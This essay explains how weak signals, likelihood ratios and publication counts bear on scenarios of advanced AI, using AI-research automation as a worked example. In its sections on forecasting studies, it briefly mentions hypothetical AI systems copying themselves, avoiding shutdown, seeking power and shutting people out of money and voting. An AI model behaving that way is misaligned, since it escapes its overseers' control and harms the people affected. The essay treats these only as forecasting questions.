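# Weak real-world signals as evidence for scenarios of advanced AI

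## Weak signals, precursors and scenarios

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous observation that is somewhat more likely if a given development is coming than if it is not. The term dates from business strategy in the 1970s, and analysts who study possible futures for companies and governments still use it. Writers about advanced artificial intelligence routinely rely on weak signals, usually without calling them that. They count research papers on a new kind of system, look at how many programmers are building with it, or note that large firms have begun to buy it, and they use such figures to construct or defend an account of where the technology is heading. The figures are often accurate, but it is harder to judge how strongly they support the account, because nobody has seen the predicted developments before and the figures measure something other than those developments.

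### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score. If a weather service often announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of those days. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, and it need not include a probability. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025) quotes the business economist Michael Porter's definition of a scenario as "not a forecast, but one possible future outcome". Planners therefore usually write several scenarios and ask what they would do in each.

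In one scenario, teams of AI agents do most AI research by 2030 with little human direction. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A writer can add detail to the scenario by describing how the agents propose experiments, write and run the code, read the results and choose what to try next, while a few people set budgets and broad aims. To turn the scenario into a forecast, somebody would have to define "most" and "little", specify what evidence would show whether the scenario had come true, and assign it a probability.

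Scenarios came into use where that last step was hardest to defend. Venugopal recounts that Herman Kahn developed the modern method at RAND, the American research organisation, in his work on nuclear war, while Gaston Berger was devising a similar approach in France to the country's long-term political and social future. Neither man had a set of comparable past cases from which to estimate probabilities.

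Advanced AI poses the same difficulty, and estimates of when it will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects the main ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which a casual reader might take for the same question, but the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, the median for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Differences in definition explain part of the spread. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training,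 in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and none of them has a track record on this question because the event has not occurred.

A scenario lets its author ask what would have to happen first, what outsiders would notice along the way and who would need to respond, without settling on a year. But nobody can score a scenario for accuracy, so readers can easily mistake a vivid one for a likely one.

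### Ansoff's weak signals and filters

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, the management theorist Igor Ansoff (1975) recalled that events had caught one firm after another by surprise since the early 1950s, and that commentators blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the firms caught by the petroleum crisis of the 1970s had such systems, and this puzzle led Ansoff to weak signals.

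Ansoff measured the strength of a signal by how much the manager knows. Mankelwicz and Kitahara set out his five levels in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At the first level, the manager has only a sense of threat or opportunity. At the second, the manager knows where the change is coming from; at the third, roughly what its effects will be, how large and when; at the fourth, which responses are available; and at the fifth, the outcome, or at least a reasonable projection of it. A weak signal leaves the manager at one of the first two levels, and Ansoff wanted firms to start searching for more information at that point. In his later scheme, which Hiltunen (2010) describes in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*, firms commit themselves step by step as their knowledge improves. Hiltunen finds the scheme mechanical and notes that Ansoff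 gave no practical case of a firm using it.

The idea caught on faster than its definition. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, argue that the concept originally lacked an accurate one, and Hiltunen reports a long dispute over whether a weak signal is a sign of an emerging issue or the issue itself. The choice matters in practice. The French futurist Michel Godet defined a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor of change that will become a strong trend. On that wording nobody can identify a weak signal until the trend has arrived, and a signal that came to nothing was never a signal at all. A definition by likelihood avoids the problem, because an observation can favour a development slightly and the development can still fail to come. (Statisticians express "favour slightly" as a likelihood ratio.)

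Ansoff also offered an explanation of why organisations miss signals that are there to see. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, describe the three filters that he placed between the outside world and any action by a firm:

- The surveillance filter consists of the methods by which an organisation gathers information. An analyst who follows only published test scores of AI systems will not see what laboratories keep to themselves.
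- The mentality filter consists of the mental models with which people interpret what they have gathered. They tend to discard whatever does not fit.
- The power filter operates when a change threatens somebody's position. Managers who would lose importance ignore the news or delay it.

This is a plausible description more than a measured result. Ilmola and Kuusi remark that organisations very seldom record weak signals while filtering them, which makes the process hard to study. The description agrees with a more recent complaint in *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) that many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies.

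Ilmola and Kuusi point out that a wide filter admits noise along with the signals that will later prove important. They also propose that group discussion deepens the analysis of signals but narrows the range people consider, which is an awkward trade-off for any team writing scenarios together.

The mentality filter can distort signals about AI toward excitement as easily as toward complacency. Sitra's *Weak signals*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund, says that people usually recognise the signals that already fit their view of the world. Someone who expects research to be automated by 2030 will therefore easily find confirmation. Numbers may make this worse. Mankelwicz and Kitahara propose, but do not test, that decision makers notice a weak signal more readily when it comes with figures. If they are right, a count of papers will get more attention than a laboratory employee's vague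 remark about how the work has changed, regardless of which is better evidence.

### Signal, precursor, indicator, trend, threshold

Hiltunen complains that writers treat "weak signal", "emerging issue", "wild card" and "early warning signal" as synonyms. Five terms are worth distinguishing, and the running scenario has an example of each.

In February 2026 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". This was a weak signal of automated AI research, because a company is more likely to say this if agents are on their way to doing most of the research than if they are not. But "instrumental" could mean anything from fixing bugs to designing the training run, and OpenAI was selling the model.

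A precursor is an event or trend that tends to come before a later development, whether or not it causes it. Graham Molitor, whose work on public policy Hiltunen summarises, held that new laws usually follow a sequence of isolated events, commentary by experts and victims, the appearance of organised groups, and adoption by a few pioneering jurisdictions. For the running scenario, the obvious precursor is AI that helps with part of the research. AI systems already write code for AI researchers, assist with the design of experiments and supply training data, as Sarma and colleagues note. It is hard to see how agents could come to do most of the research without passing through that stage, though they could also stay there. This precursor may also be a cause, since in a model by Tom Davidson that Sarma and colleagues discuss, even partial automation speeds up the research that leads to fuller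 automation.

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly to track something they cannot observe directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes one called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. In December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon serves as a proxy for a system's capacity to work unsupervised, so it is useful only to the extent that it tracks that capacity.

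A trend is a sustained direction in such measurements. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially from one generation of models to the next, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above the trend line. A single reading of an indicator can't establish a trend, and predicting from a trend requires the further assumption that whatever drove the growth will continue.

A warning threshold is a value, chosen in advance, at which someone commits to reconsidering a scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI systems show that they can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if the share of AI research that AI systems substantially automate passes 50 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold is almost the same as the running scenario. A planner who waited for it would learn that agents were doing most AI research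 only at about the time they began to do so, and would want an earlier threshold as well.

### From an observation to a change in the scenario

To use a weak signal, an analyst starts with an observation, explains why it bears on the scenario, and changes the scenario accordingly. Three observations are natural candidates for the scenario of automated AI research, and each needs its own explanation.

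More papers on AI agents are appearing, which might mean that researchers are shifting their effort towards the problems that agents must overcome before they can run experiments alone. Programmers are also publishing more agent repositories (online stores of a software project's code), which might mean that people outside the large laboratories are building the tools that teams of agents would need. More firms are deploying agents too, which might matter because a firm that leaves an agent to work unattended has presumably found it reliable enough.

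A weak signal can lead to a small change. A scenario writer might bring forward the year in which agents take over routine experiments, add a branch in which agents spread through ordinary businesses but not through research, or become slightly more confident in the existing scenario. Making no change is also legitimate if the writer has looked for a sound reason to make one and found none.

Most errors occur in the reason for treating an observation as a sign of a scenario. This claim rests on individual cases, because nobody has counted the errors. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, attracted wide public attention. Its accounts and posts were public, so the activity was easy to observe. Security researchers then revealed exposed databases and found that people had been directing much of that activity. This removed the reason for treating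 the posts as a sign that agents had begun to organise themselves on a large scale.

Test scores can likewise be accurate but weak evidence of ability. A model may score higher on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing systems, because test material leaked into its training data. Researchers have documented such leaks across widely used benchmarks.

American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. An observer who counted electric motors and expected the gains within a few years would have been right about the count and the direction of change, but decades too early. Sarma and colleagues, who cite this history, warn against applying it mechanically to AI, because software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A writer who uses a signal as evidence for a scenario therefore has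 to argue for the lag they assume.

Other people can repeat a count and see what a writer has changed in a scenario, but writers often don't state why the count justifies the change, so nobody can object to the reasoning. Once written out, the reasoning behind the three candidate signals (papers, repositories and deployments) looks rather vulnerable. Papers may multiply because a topic is fashionable. A repository may hold a weekend experiment that its author abandoned. A firm may deploy an agent to answer customers' emails, which has little to do with research. All three counts could also rise because of enthusiasm about agents, without any laboratory getting closer to handing over its research.

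Outsiders would also see the work in the running scenario late, because it would happen largely inside a few companies. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They want the laboratories to measure it internally, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. Papers, repositories and deployments are indirect signals, but they remain worth reading while competing companies have reasons not to publish such internal measurements.

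### Forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners, mostly in the American government, use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around. The recommendation comes from a synthesis of other people's work, so it rests on argument and not on new data. Language models largely drafted the text, which the researchers checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues still hold that trends in computing power, investment and the returns to larger models carry predictive information. Someone must also still decide which scenarios are plausible enough to deserve a plan, and weak signals can inform that decision.

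Sarma and colleagues draw their reasoning from defence planning. Officials may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they plan without waiting to agree. They identify plausible, important contingencies for which the country is unprepared, and work out responses. A probability alone helps them less than it seems to, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether any particular action would change that figure. Experts may still be divided about advanced AI when the important decisions are due, so Sarma and colleagues want planners to prepare for a range of futures before anyone can say which is coming, or when.

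## How strongly a weak signal supports a scenario

How much a weak signal should change the estimated probability of a scenario depends on how probable the scenario seemed beforehand and how much more likely the signal is if the scenario is coming than if it is not. Rough numbers for both are enough to calculate the change. For advanced AI, these numbers are mostly guesses, but writing them down shows which guesses matter, and the change often turns out to be small.

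### Likelihood ratios and odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a signal if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Take the running scenario of automated AI research by 2030, and suppose that a large laboratory stops hiring junior research engineers. An analyst might put the chance of this at 30 per cent if the scenario is coming and 15 per cent if it is not, since companies also stop hiring for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 2. (Both percentages are invented.)

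A ratio of 2 does not double the probability of the scenario. It doubles the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the signal and "posterior" means after it. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. A signal that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 9, or 2 chances in 11, which is about 18 per cent. The same signal would take someone who started at 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of a signal and still disagree about the scenario. Moving from 10 per cent to an even chance would take a signal that multiplies the odds by 9.

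A striking signal can have a ratio of exactly 1. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates on stage an agent that writes a complete research paper overnight. A company with a product to sell would probably stage such a demonstration whether or not its agents were about to take over research. If the probability is 80 per cent in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however astonished the audience is. Astonishment reflects how unlikely the audience thought the event was, but the event's value as evidence depends only on the ratio of its probability under the scenario to its probability otherwise. A dull event can be much better evidence. Suppose the probability that a laboratory quietly reassigns most of its computing budget to experiments run by agents is 4 per cent under the scenario and 1 per cent otherwise. Learning that it has done so gives a ratio of 4, which raises the probability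 of the scenario from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

The rule also applies to signals that fail to appear. In the hiring example, the probability that the laboratory carries on hiring is 70 per cent if the scenario is coming and 85 per cent if it is not. The ratio of the two is 0.82, which lowers a starting probability of 10 per cent for the scenario to a little over 8 per cent. A writer who would become more confident in a scenario on seeing a signal has to become less confident after looking for it and not finding it, though usually by less if the signal was unlikely anyway.

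Counting past cases can give both probabilities for steps toward the scenario that have happened many times, such as an AI research topic going from obscurity to prominence. It can't give either probability for the scenario as a whole, because nobody has a set of past worlds in which agents did or did not take over AI research.

### A signal with a measured ratio

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used software to extract keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025, then counted the papers for each keyword and year. Several major topics stayed marginal for years and then grew sharply within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and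 reward, grew steadily, increasing almost ninefold over the whole period.

They then asked whether a jump leaves traces in the publication record before it happens, and defined a warning flag. A topic receives the flag in a given year only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- **Recency.** The keyword first reached three papers a year within the preceding three years.
- **Acceleration.** The count grew at least 2.5-fold in at least one of the two latest yearly intervals.
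- **Spread.** The keyword appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Scale.** The topic had between 5 and 300 papers that year, which excludes both stray mentions and established fields.

Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, applied the flag to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, and followed those topics through 2023–2025. They counted a topic as having "exploded" if its highest annual paper count in that period was at least three times its 2022 count.

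| | Surged in 2023–2025 | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged in 2022 | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

They report that 27 per cent of flagged topics surged, against a base rate of 13.5 per cent for all 223, and that 63 per cent of the topics that surged had a flag. They do not give a likelihood ratio, but it can be calculated from the table. Of the 30 topics that surged, 19 (63.3 per cent) had a flag. Of the 193 that did not, 52 (26.9 per cent) had one. The likelihood ratio for a flag is therefore about 2.35 (63.3 divided by 26.9), and for no flag it is 0.50 (36.7 divided by 73.1).

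Applying the rule to these figures gives the reported result. The prior odds of a surge were 30 to 193. Multiplying them by 2.35 gives 19 to 52, so the probability rises from 13.5 to 27 per cent. Without a flag it falls to about 7 per cent. A flag therefore roughly doubles the odds and its absence halves them. This is useful for someone deciding what to read, but nearly three in four flagged topics never surged. Federated learning (training a model on data that stays on many separate devices) had a flag in 2022 and peaked at 2.5 times its count for that year. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, had no flag because the topic was too old to pass the recency test, yet it grew 4.4-fold.

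The ratio is more useful to a scenario writer than the 27 per cent, because the 27 per cent also depends on how common surges were. In a period when only 5 per cent of topics surged, the same ratio would give a flagged topic about an 11 per cent chance of surging.

Even so, the 2.35 figure is uncertain. It depends on only 30 surges, and a standard 95 per cent interval around it runs from about 1.6 to 3.4. That interval assumes 223 separate topics, but some of them overlap. Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking, for example, lists "large language model" and "large language models" as different topics with different scores. The test was also less blind than the frozen thresholds suggest, because they chose what to measure after studying five past surges. At least two of those, large language models and a technique for rendering scenes called 3D Gaussian splatting, took off in 2023 or later,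 inside the test period. The conferences also accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so part of any threefold rise is growth of the whole field. Khanbayov and Kurban describe the flag as a screening heuristic with a known hit rate in one retrospective test, and warn that it may not transfer to other fields.

Agents are among the topics they flag in the 2025 data. Under the label "Agent / LLM agents" (an LLM agent is one built on a large language model), they counted 1 paper in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 51 in 2025, at four of the five conferences. The count more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, but 51 papers were about a quarter of one per cent of the 19,800 that the conferences accepted in 2025, and 125 other topics met the four criteria that year. If the flag works as well as it did in 2022, about 34 of these 126 topics will surge by 2028.

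### From flagged papers to automated research

The flag was designed to anticipate a surge in papers, so it is only indirect evidence that agents will do most AI research by 2030. A flag makes a surge in research on agents more likely, and a surge makes that scenario somewhat more likely. Both steps are uncertain, so the evidence weakens at each one, and it is easy to underestimate how much.

Suppose an analyst gives the scenario a 10 per cent chance, and research on agents has a 40 per cent chance of surging if the scenario is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, but they imply a 13 per cent overall chance of a surge, close to the base rate that Khanbayov and Kurban measured.

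Of 1,000 imagined futures, the scenario comes true in 100, and research on agents surges in 40 of those. The flag precedes about 25 of the 40 surges and is a false alarm in about 16 of the 60 futures without a surge, for a total of roughly 42 flags. In the 900 futures where the scenario fails, research surges in 90, with about 57 flags, and doesn't surge in 810, with about 218 false alarms, for a total of 275 flags. A flag is therefore about 42 per cent likely if the scenario is true and 31 per cent likely if it is false. Calculated from unrounded figures, the likelihood ratio is 1.36, which raises the scenario's probability from 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

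The flag has a ratio of only 1.36 for the scenario, because it is evidence only about whether the surge will happen, and most flags are false alarms whether or not the scenario is true. Multiplying the ratios of the two links would be a mistake, since multiplication is for separate pieces of evidence about the same hypothesis. The flag has a ratio of 2.35 for a surge, and a surge has a ratio of 4 for the scenario (0.4 divided by 0.1), so multiplying them would give 9.4 and raise a probability of 10 per cent to 51 per cent.

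An early warning of the surge, however accurate, can't support the scenario more strongly than the surge itself would. Even if the surge were certain, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and the scenario's probability would be 31 per cent. Better bibliometrics would therefore help less than a better argument about why a surge in papers on agents matters.

That argument is weak at present. Many papers on agents concern customer service, web browsing or games, and would appear even if human researchers kept their jobs. If the chance of a surge without the scenario were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the likelihood ratio for a flag would drop to 1.10, and the probability of the scenario would rise from 10 per cent to 11. A surge could even be evidence against the scenario. Laboratories that are close to automating their research have good reason to stop publishing about it, and if they account for enough of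 the papers, a surge would be slightly more likely without the scenario. The conclusion therefore depends on a guess about how surges relate to the scenario, although the measurements linking flags to surges are reasonably good.

The calculation also assumes that the scenario affects the flag only through the surge, which might be wrong. If agents are already writing many conference papers, some of them about agents, the progress that leads to the scenario would raise the counts directly, and a flag would be worth somewhat more than 1.36. The analyst would need a separate estimate of that effect, which nobody has.

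### Several signals with one cause

Writers seldom rely on a single figure. A typical case for the scenario would combine the counts of papers, repositories and deployments. If each count has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 and the three are independent, the ratios multiply to about 2.5, and the scenario's probability rises from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent, a larger increase than the hiring freeze produced.

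Independence here means that growth in repositories is no more common where papers have also grown than where they haven't, both among futures in which the scenario is true and among those in which it is false. The three counts are unlikely to meet this condition, because one wave of investment or enthusiasm would raise them all. In the extreme case, where the counts reflect only that wave, a person who has seen one could predict the other two, so the other two add no evidence and the scenario stays at 13 per cent.

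With real signals, the probability of the scenario falls somewhere between 13 and 22 per cent. To find out where, the analyst should estimate how likely repositories are to have grown, given the surge in papers on agents, both if the scenario is true and if it is false. If the estimates are 80 per cent and 75 per cent (invented again), the ratio for the repositories is 1.07, and both signals together bring the probability of the scenario to about 14 per cent. An analyst who had considered the repositories in isolation might in good faith have given a much larger ratio.

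Double counting can occur even within one dataset. Four overlapping keywords ("agent", "agents", "llm agents" and "multi-agent system") passed Khanbayov and Kurban's test in 2025, with yearly growth of between 4.3-fold and 11-fold. They sensibly treat the four as one research programme of more than 150 papers. Someone who took them for four separate warnings, each with a ratio of 2.35, would raise their estimate of the chance of a surge from 13.5 per cent to 83 per cent, whereas a single warning would raise it to 27 per cent. This error is easy to catch because the keywords are obviously different names for the same topic, but it is harder to catch when the duplicates are a conference statistic, a download chart and a survey of company executives.

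### What forecasters expect to learn from a signal

The calculations above start from a signal that has already arrived. An analyst deciding what to watch also needs to consider how likely each signal is to appear, because a signal with a high ratio is of little use if it will almost certainly never appear. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure usefulness in this sense. The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, and concerned the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That outcome is very different from the running scenario, but the method would apply there too.

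Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term forecasting questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events, at least 10 per cent likely, that would change that probability a great deal. The interviewers traced a path through successive dates, with each event leading to a later one, and drew the result as a tree. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview yielded one of the most valuable questions. A team of writers then turned the events into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding the answers.

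Eight superforecasters rated the questions, first in about a minute each, and then at roughly 20 minutes each for those that survived. For every question they estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief about another question. They describe the formula in an appendix. Let *u* be the person's current probability of the outcome, *q* the probability that the event happens, and *u₁* and *u₀* the probability of the outcome if the event does or does not happen. Then:

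value of information = *q* × D(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*u₀*, *u*)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a question with a yes-or-no answer:

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The formula weights each possible change in belief by how likely the person thinks it is. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the event would not change the belief, so both distances are zero and the question has no value. Since people who are nearly certain have little left to learn, McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the highest value possible for that person, which is the value of learning the outcome itself. A score of 5 per cent means the answer would remove, on average, a twentieth of the person's uncertainty.

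For example, one superforecaster was asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, internet access, housing or jobs. The superforecaster thought this only 0.5 per cent likely, but would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent if it happened. The formula gives this question 25 per cent of the maximum score. An unlikely event can therefore still score well if it would greatly change the forecaster's estimate.

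By the same measure, and with the invented numbers used above, an analyst who waited for the flag for papers on agents would expect to reduce their uncertainty about the scenario by only about 0.7 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. They also put some of the questions to 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk. The table shows some of the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

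| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34 | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, housing or work | Interviews | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68 | 0.64 |
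| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Website | 0.28 | not asked |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Website | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | Website | 0.14 | 4.19 |
| By 2030, AI buys goods and services for companies on a large scale | Interviews | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The best question removes about 6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, while no popular question from the websites removes more than 0.28 per cent. Two of the popular questions, about chess and films, round to zero. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). For later questions, the difference was similar in size but could have been chance. However, the comparison favours the interview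 questions, because most of the 13 had reached the final survey by scoring well in the quick round, whereas McCaslin and colleagues chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. The websites' users also hadn't been trying to write questions that bear on extinction.

Intelligence parity would be a dramatic event, but it would have little evidential value for the superforecasters. They gave it a 53 per cent chance, and on average their probability of extinction would not change if it happened. The experts ranked it third in evidential value among the 13 questions that both groups rated. A likelihood ratio depends on someone's view of how the world works, and a writer who cites machine intelligence as a sign of danger is relying on a view that many careful readers don't share.

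Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, measures how much customers pay for deployed AI, and is the entry most like the figures that scenario writers use. It scored 1.68 per cent, second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030, and they expected a doubling every two years to raise their probability of extinction 2.5-fold on average. But a few large answers account for much of that. When McCaslin and colleagues put each person's answers on a common scale, revenue fell to about the average. The experts, who thought sustained doubling less likely, expected to change their estimate by only a fifth. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing from the other deployment figure in the table, on AI that buys things for companies. A deployment figure's value as evidence seems to depend heavily on what firms are deploying and how much money it involves.

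All these averages are fragile because they come from so few respondents. The average of 3.55 percentage points across eight people includes 25 points from the one person described above; the other seven averaged about 0.5. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group, so the order of the table could easily change in a larger study. Some forecasters' first answers also often implied that extinction together with a given event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible, and the survey had to prompt them to revise.

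McCaslin and colleagues also tested how signals combine by asking seven superforecasters to consider all sixteen combinations of answers to four leading questions. These covered the mass deaths, the exclusion from money and voting, an AI that developers must shut down because it seeks power, and expert agreement that extinction-level pathogens will become feasible. If all four events happened, the group's probability of extinction would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94 per cent to about 10 per cent. In the earlier survey, the average increases for the four questions taken singly were 23-fold, 13-fold, 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold. Multiplying these gives a rise of about 1,400-fold, which would put the probability of extinction far above 100 per cent. The discrepancy arises partly because single extreme answers inflated the earlier averages. It must also partly reflect overlap between the events, since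 if AI has killed a million people, an AI has probably already been caught seeking power.

### How much near-term evidence can settle

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about advanced AI only because they expect different near-term events, in which case a few years of evidence would bring them together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

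The researchers were looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They rated each crux by how much two people should expect its answer to reduce their disagreement, a companion measure to the value of information. One of the best questions due to be answered by 2030 would be expected to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of opponents.

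Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore came from differing expectations for the years after 2030. Both groups gave a probability of around 90 per cent that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The discussions changed participants' estimates little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the small shifts, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

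One of the strongest near-term cruxes was whether METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates, or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, said that a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them. Counts of papers, repositories and deployments are more like these weak cruxes than like a test for a specific ability.

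Two things help explain why even the best crux was expected to remove only a small part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The two sides also differ over which events are informative. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers learn to align AI with human intentions, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and visible attempts by AI to gain power, so an answer that changed one group's view would often not change the other's. Several answers together might remove more of the disagreement than one, but the researchers cannot say how much more because they did not ask how the cruxes were correlated.

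Both studies probably understate how strong weak signals can be in general, because a question due in 2030 is so far from an outcome in 2100. The experts surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues rated questions due between 2040 and 2070 at 5.9 per cent of the maximum on average, against 0.63 per cent for those due in 2030. The superforecasters' ratings showed no clear difference. For a scenario set in 2030, signals from the next few years are much closer to the outcome, and some could be stronger than anything in the table, but no comparable survey exists for that scenario.

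A signal's wording can even affect whether it counts for or against a scenario. The concerned experts in the conditional-trees study thought extinction almost twice as likely if AI systems had shut many people out of money and voting. A reader objected that such a scandal might reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that this was possible. Only four to six experts had answered each question. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group had expected to become less worried after incidents that killed many people or caused great damage, largely because society would respond. A visible step towards automated AI research could likewise provoke rules that delay such research.

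The changes of mind in these studies are people's predictions of how they would respond to the answers. The first questions resolve in 2030, and only then can anyone check whether the forecasters respond as they said they would. We already have a small reason to doubt this. Between July 2023 and the follow-up survey in the first half of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or thinking through the scenarios, may have caused this. Both changes were larger than the average change that the superforecasters had predicted for most of the questions.

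## What research output can show

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. Databases list tens of millions of papers with their dates, authors, keywords and references, and anyone can repeat a count. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes bibliometrics among the statistical methods of forecasting, many of which extrapolate the trend of some measurable quantity. For the scenario in which agents do most AI research by 2030, the obvious quantity to use is the number of papers about agents, but its value as evidence depends on what makes it rise or fall.

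### Attention, effort and capability

A count of papers mostly reflects how many researchers chose to work on a topic. In astrophysics, for example, the review *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025) follows 13 clusters of related research from 2003 to 2023. Three of them grew strongly, especially after 2015, in large part because the first detection of gravitational waves gave researchers new data to interpret. The review warns against forecasting from such surges, which seldom last because researchers and funding agencies find other subjects more appealing.

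Some of the growth in a research topic comes from researchers leaving other topics. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. After physicists found a scalable way to make it in 2004, large numbers of researchers moved over from neighbouring subjects such as carbon nanotubes, and many of the subjects they left began to shrink, even though nanotubes had not become any less useful.

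Citation counts measure how much other researchers notice and use a piece of work, but they also depend on which papers a database includes. In Scopus, a large commercial database, China and the United States have roughly equal numbers of AI papers, but the Chinese papers have far fewer citations. Klavans and colleagues wonder whether this is partly because Scopus covers technical literature better in English than in Chinese.

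None of these figures measures what an AI system can do. A paper about an agent that fails to complete an experiment raises the count as much as a paper about one that succeeds. Chess ratings do measure capability, because they come from games won and lost. Gruetzemacher and colleagues single out a forecast based on these ratings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook on AI, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

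Research effort often leads to progress, so paper counts have some value as evidence. But a writer who relies on them still has to argue that the effort will succeed, and roughly when.

### How the Joint Research Centre finds weak signals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, uses publication counts to search for emerging technologies. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, describe 221 of them, which the centre detected during 2024. They assume that a new technology will show up as a sudden increase in publications. The search has four steps:

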